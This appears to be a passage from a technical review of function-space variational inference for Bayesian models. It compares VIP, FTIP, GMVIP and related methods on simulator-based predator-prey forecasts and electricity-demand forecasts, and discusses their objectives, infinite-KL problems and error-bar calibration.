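VIP's errors were less than a third as large as those of the ABC methods, even though the ABC methods had the correct simulator. Its lead in NLL was much smaller than its lead in RMSE, so its error bars fitted its errors badly. A constant standard deviation would give VIP the same NLL only if it were about seven times the best value or less than half of it. Only the sparse GP had a better NLL than the best constant standard deviation would give for its own errors. These forecasts were all of one simulated trajectory, so the ranking could change with another.

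### From weights to functions

VIP belongs to a group of methods that approximate the posterior over functions instead of the posterior over weights. One reason to do this is that many weight settings give the same function. For example, if f(x) = (θ₁ + θ₂)x and both weights have standard normal priors, an approximation that shifts θ₁ up by 3 and θ₂ down by 3 leaves the distribution of f unchanged but adds 9 to the KL term of the ELBO. The KL divergence between the two distributions over functions is zero.

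The KL divergence between distributions over functions can never exceed the one between the corresponding distributions over weights, so the ELBO over functions is at least as close to the log marginal likelihood. The other motive is that it is hard to tell what a prior over weights implies about the function, or to build existing knowledge into it, as Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022) point out in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*. With a GP kernel, a modeller can specify directly that the function is smooth or periodic.

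*Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* therefore trains a network's weight distribution against a prior over functions, such as a GP. The paper proves that the KL divergence between two random functions equals the largest KL divergence between their values at any finite set of inputs. Searching all such sets is impossible, so the method draws a new set at each training step, partly from the data and partly from the surrounding region, and uses the average instead of the maximum. The network's function values also have no known density, so the method estimates the gradient of the KL term from samples with the spectral Stein gradient estimator.

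The ordinary ELBO has no term for the variance in a gap in the training data, but a measurement point placed there adds one. If the prior and the network have equal means at that point, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, the KL divergence there is 1.8. But the limit that Foong and colleagues proved for mean-field networks with one hidden layer still applies.

### An infinite objective

Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) proved in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that this objective often makes no sense. The KL divergence is infinite for every setting of the network if the prior is a GP with infinitely many degrees of freedom and the approximating network has finitely many weights and any of the usual activations.

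For example, suppose a squared-exponential GP prior is approximated by random straight lines, f(x) = a + bx. The value of a line at 0 is always the average of its values at −1 and 1, but under the GP this equality has probability zero. The KL divergence between the approximation and the prior is therefore infinite. With only two measurement points the divergence is finite, because a line can pass through any two values, but a third point makes it infinite. For a network with 151 weights and biases, the divergence becomes infinite at 152 points.

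The problem does not occur if the prior and the approximation are networks of the same architecture, because the divergence between them is then no larger than the divergence between their weight distributions. It still occurs with one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of different widths.

Small measurement sets keep the objective finite but understate the divergence, because an average over sets is smaller than the maximum. Burt and colleagues tested the effect on Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is known and the two kinds of KL divergence are equal. With 20 radial basis functions and 40 noisy observations, every version that used measurement sets overfitted. The version that drew new sets at each step came closest to the exact posterior. Adding the Stein estimator generally made the approximation worse, and much worse on two of the real data sets (Boston and Concrete). Burt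 and colleagues left out the rescaling of the KL term that the original method uses to reduce overfitting, so the published method may do better.

Wild and colleagues avoid the infinity by replacing the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other. For two Gaussians in one dimension, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the squared distance is

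(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

This stays finite even if one standard deviation is zero. Their method treats both the prior and the posterior as Gaussian distributions over functions whose square has a finite average over the inputs. The posterior mean can be a deep network, and a kernel determines the error bars.

With this change, training no longer minimises the KL divergence to the exact posterior, and Wild and colleagues acknowledge that a strict Bayesian would have to keep that divergence. They argue that a more general objective is legitimate because priors, likelihoods and computing power are all imperfect in practice. The Wasserstein distance also penalises overconfidence only weakly. Reducing a standard deviation from the prior's value of 1 to zero adds only 1 to the squared distance. Unlike the KL divergence, the distance also changes with the units of the target, so rescaling the data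 can alter the balance between fit and prior.

Other methods keep a KL divergence but make it easier to compute. Ortega and colleagues describe one from 2022 that replaces the network with a linear function of its weights, so the function values at chosen inputs become Gaussian. In *Functional Variational Inference based on Stochastic Process Generators*, Ma and Hernández-Lobato (2021) designed a family of random functions for which much of the objective has an exact formula. *Function-space Inference with Sparse Implicit Processes* adds inducing points and allows non-Gaussian predictions.

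VIP is simpler than all of these. Its KL divergence is only over the coefficients that combine its sampled functions. It does not need the prior's density, so anything that can produce sample functions, including a simulator, can serve as the prior.

### A simulator as the prior

In October 2026, Ortega and colleagues used the Lotka–Volterra simulator as the prior. They drew α, β, δ and γ from distributions centred near 1.5, 1, 0.75 and 1, along with random starting populations, and solved the equations. Another 20 draws served as targets. For each target, they gave the methods noisy values at 80 time points up to time 15 and none from 15 to 20, then scored the forecasts against the noise-free values from 20 to 30. The prior was correct because the targets were drawn from it, unlike the network prior in the earlier test.

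Small cycles in this system have a period of 2π/√(αγ), typically about 5.1 time units. The spread of α and γ changes the period by about 11% either way, which is enough to shift a trajectory by half a cycle by time 25. A forecast made without data therefore covers almost every stage of the cycle. The observations span about three cycles, which should determine the timing quite well.

Fitting VIP to the observations improved its predictions of the trajectory, reducing the RMSE from 0.63 for the unfitted prior to 0.50, but made them severely overconfident, raising the NLL from 0.90 to 11.32. VIP's 90% intervals contained only 72% of the held-out values, compared with 90% for the prior's.

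Ortega and colleagues attribute this to VIP only being able to mix its 20 prior draws, the limitation already described for the cosine curve. Observations at 80 times can determine the mixing coefficients closely, so the forecast can hardly vary. Also, because the equations contain the product uv, a weighted sum of two solutions is generally not a solution, and there is no reason to expect coefficients that reproduce the first 15 time units to work later.

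They measured this damage by fitting the Lotka–Volterra equations to each sampled forecast and computing the share of its squared rate of change that the equations did not explain. The share was 65% for VIP and nearly zero for draws from the simulator.

More functions help considerably:

| Functions in VIP | RMSE | NLL | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 11.32 ± 5.01 | 72% |
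| 64 | 0.37 | 6.20 ± 5.87 | 87% |
| 128 | 0.36 | 7.93 ± 7.62 | 89% |
| 256 | 0.35 | 9.97 ± 9.71 | 89% |

The NLL seems to contradict the other columns, but its standard errors suggest that a single trajectory may be responsible. When one of 20 values is enormous and the rest are small, the standard error of the mean almost equals the mean. With 256 functions, the figures are consistent with an NLL near 194 on one trajectory and an average of about 0.26 on the other 19. Ortega and colleagues mention one difficult trajectory with unusually large swings. On this reading, VIP with enough functions forecast most trajectories well and failed badly on one.

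### A flow over the coefficients

VIP gives its coefficients a Gaussian distribution. Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen (2026), in *Flow-Transformed Implicit Processes for Function-Space Variational Inference*, replaced it with a more flexible one. Their method, FTIP, draws a standard normal vector ε and passes it through an invertible neural network T, called a normalizing flow, to get the coefficients a = T(ε). Because T is invertible, the density of a has a formula,

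log q(a) = log p(ε) − log |det ∂T/∂ε|,

and the KL term remains computable. The coefficients can now have a skewed distribution or one with several peaks.

On the predator-prey forecasts with 20 functions, FTIP reached an NLL of 1.04 and a coverage of 82%, though its RMSE rose to 0.57. This large an improvement in the error bars probably comes from the objective or from how far training got, rather than from the flexibility of the flow. For a fixed set of functions and Gaussian noise, the exact posterior over the coefficients is already Gaussian, as Ma and colleagues noted when they designed VIP, so the best possible flow under the ordinary ELBO would reproduce VIP.

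The flow paper uses the α version of the ELBO, as Ma and colleagues did on the standard regression data, and the choice of α affects its results. On Protein, VIP and FTIP both had an NLL of 3.02 with α = 0.5. With α = 1, FTIP's NLL fell to 2.60 and VIP's to 2.98, but FTIP's RMSE rose from 4.96 to 5.45.

In one of the paper's examples, each observation comes at random from one of two curves. FTIP's sampled functions follow both curves, which describes the observations well and is what such an objective rewards. But the randomness is in the data, so the spread between the curves is noise that the model represents as uncertainty about the function. A user who used that spread to choose where to measure next would keep measuring in the same place.

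FTIP's advantage over VIP also varies between papers by the same group. On a large data set for predicting a song's year, FTIP had an NLL of 3.41 against 3.66 for VIP in the June 2026 paper, but 3.63 against 3.64 in the October paper, which used a different protocol. In forecasts of how far a pedestrian will walk in the next 12 time steps, the flow lowered the NLL from 1.42 to 1.26 but slightly raised the RMSE. Ortega and colleagues concede that a flow can only partly compensate if the sampled functions lack the right shapes.

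### A fresh draw for every function

The October paper instead changes how the posterior produces functions. Its method, the generalized Matheron variational implicit process (GMVIP), takes its name from Matheron's rule, which turns a random draw from a GP prior into a draw from the posterior by adding a correction. It works as follows:

1. Draw a large set of functions from the prior once, and estimate from them the covariance K(x, x′) between the values at any two inputs.
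2. For each posterior function, draw a new function g from the prior.
3. Draw values u for the inducing inputs Z from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and covariance are learned.
4. Return f(x) = g(x) + K(x, Z) K(Z, Z)⁻¹ [u − g(Z)].

At the inducing inputs, f equals u. Elsewhere, the size of the correction to the prior draw g depends on the prior covariance, and f equals g where the inducing inputs carry no information. When the prior and the inducing inputs are fixed, training adjusts only the Gaussian for u and the noise variance. The KL term measures how far the Gaussian for u is from its prior, so it has an exact formula.

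For example, suppose the only inducing input is at time 10, and the function's values at times 10 and 25 each have prior variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. A fresh draw has g(10) = 0.8 and g(25) = −0.5, and the learned distribution gives u = 0.2. The result at time 25 is −0.5 + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.68. If u were known exactly, the forecast at time 25 would still have a variance of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, all of it from the fresh draws of g.

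If the prior is a GP and K is its exact kernel, the construction gives the same variational sparse GP that was used on the solar record, with the same variance formula. The sparse GP returns to its prior width far from the inducing inputs, and GMVIP thus extends this behavior to simulators and networks.

For other priors, Ortega and colleagues prove only that the method preserves the prior's mean and covariance, provided that K is exact. Other properties of the prior can change, because the method combines the values u with the remaining shape of an unrelated draw g. In the simulator, this can combine the timing of a fast-cycling trajectory with the values of a slow one. Even before GMVIP was fitted to data, the Lotka–Volterra equations left 31% of its functions' squared rate of change unexplained, and the additive correction can produce negative numbers of animals.

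GMVIP still made the best forecasts of the 20 trajectories. Using 512 simulated functions and 96 inducing times, it had an RMSE of 0.32, an NLL of 0.51 ± 0.29 and a coverage of 90%. FTIP with 256 functions came close, at 0.33, 0.72 ± 0.37 and 95%. Much of GMVIP's large lead over the 20-function versions therefore came from the size of their function sets. Its lead over VIP with 256 functions came mostly from avoiding one catastrophic forecast error.

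The comparison also omits the obvious competitor, a method that infers the simulator's unknowns from the observations. There are only six unknowns, four rates and two starting populations, and the resulting forecasts would obey the equations exactly. Ortega and colleagues excluded such methods because they wanted to test inference that treats the simulator as a black box. Ma and colleagues had at least included ABC.

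On the standard regression data, removing the fresh draws from GMVIP caused severe overconfidence on several small data sets but slightly improved the scores on Naval, Power and Protein. On a large data set of flight delays, the full method took about five times as long per training step as VIP and used 22 times as much memory.

### A day of electricity demand

The second forecasting test in the October paper uses past records as the prior instead of a simulator. Each target is a 48-hour record of one customer's electricity use, measured every 15 minutes in 2014. The methods were given the first 24 hours and forecast the next 24. For the prior, they were given 2,048 records from 2011 to 2013, taken from the same part of the year and the same kind of day (weekday or weekend), whose first day most resembled the target's. GMVIP placed its inducing points at the 96 observed times. In effect,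 it takes a historical record, replaces the first day with values close to the observed ones, and shifts the second day accordingly.

Plain Gaussian conditioning, the simplest competing method that needs no training, computes the mean and covariance of the 2,048 records and uses them in the standard GP formulas. The table gives means over 75 windows, with the median NLL in the last column.

| Method | RMSE | Coverage of 90% intervals | NLL | Median NLL |
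|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical records, unadjusted | 55.5 | 86% | 5.31 | 4.30 |
| VIP, 20 records | 60.9 | 26% | 99.19 | 10.05 |
| FTIP, 20 records | 68.0 | 68% | 10.03 | 4.88 |
| Gaussian conditioning | 48.4 | 87% | 6.63 | 4.36 |
| GMVIP | 49.1 | 87% | 4.35 | 4.08 |

Fitting VIP to the first day made its forecast of the second day worse on every measure than that of the unadjusted records. The row for Gaussian conditioning helps to explain why. If VIP used all 2,048 records instead of 20, its prior would have the same mean and covariance as Gaussian conditioning, and with the same noise variance its exact posterior would be identical. The two rows therefore differ mainly in the number of records, and coverage rises from 26% with 20 records to 87% with 2,048. This supports Ortega and colleagues' explanation, but it also means that mixing prior draws does not harm coverage here if there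 are enough of them.

GMVIP and Gaussian conditioning are hard to separate by RMSE. Their mean RMSEs differ by 0.6, but each mean has a standard error of about 15 because a few customers use far more electricity than the rest. GMVIP's median RMSE is slightly lower (16.2 against 17.0). GMVIP also has the better mean NLL (4.35 against 6.63). This may be because its fresh draws can reproduce rare, large departures to which a Gaussian assigns almost no probability. The gap could also come from the noise variance, which GMVIP learned from the data, whereas Gaussian conditioning kept a fixed noise standard deviation, 5% of the variation in the observed day. A few misses with overly narrow error bars would be enough to produce the higher mean NLL. The test does not include Gaussian conditioning with a fitted noise variance, which would show which explanation is right.

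Ortega and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves. They kept VIP at the 20 functions used in the original paper and gave every learned method 500 training steps, with no validation data to decide when to stop. They varied the number of functions only for the predator-prey forecasts, where it made a large difference. Their version of VIP also seems to lack a kernel constant that would have widened its error bars. VIP's 26% coverage therefore comes from one small configuration, and a larger or better-tuned version would probably do much better.
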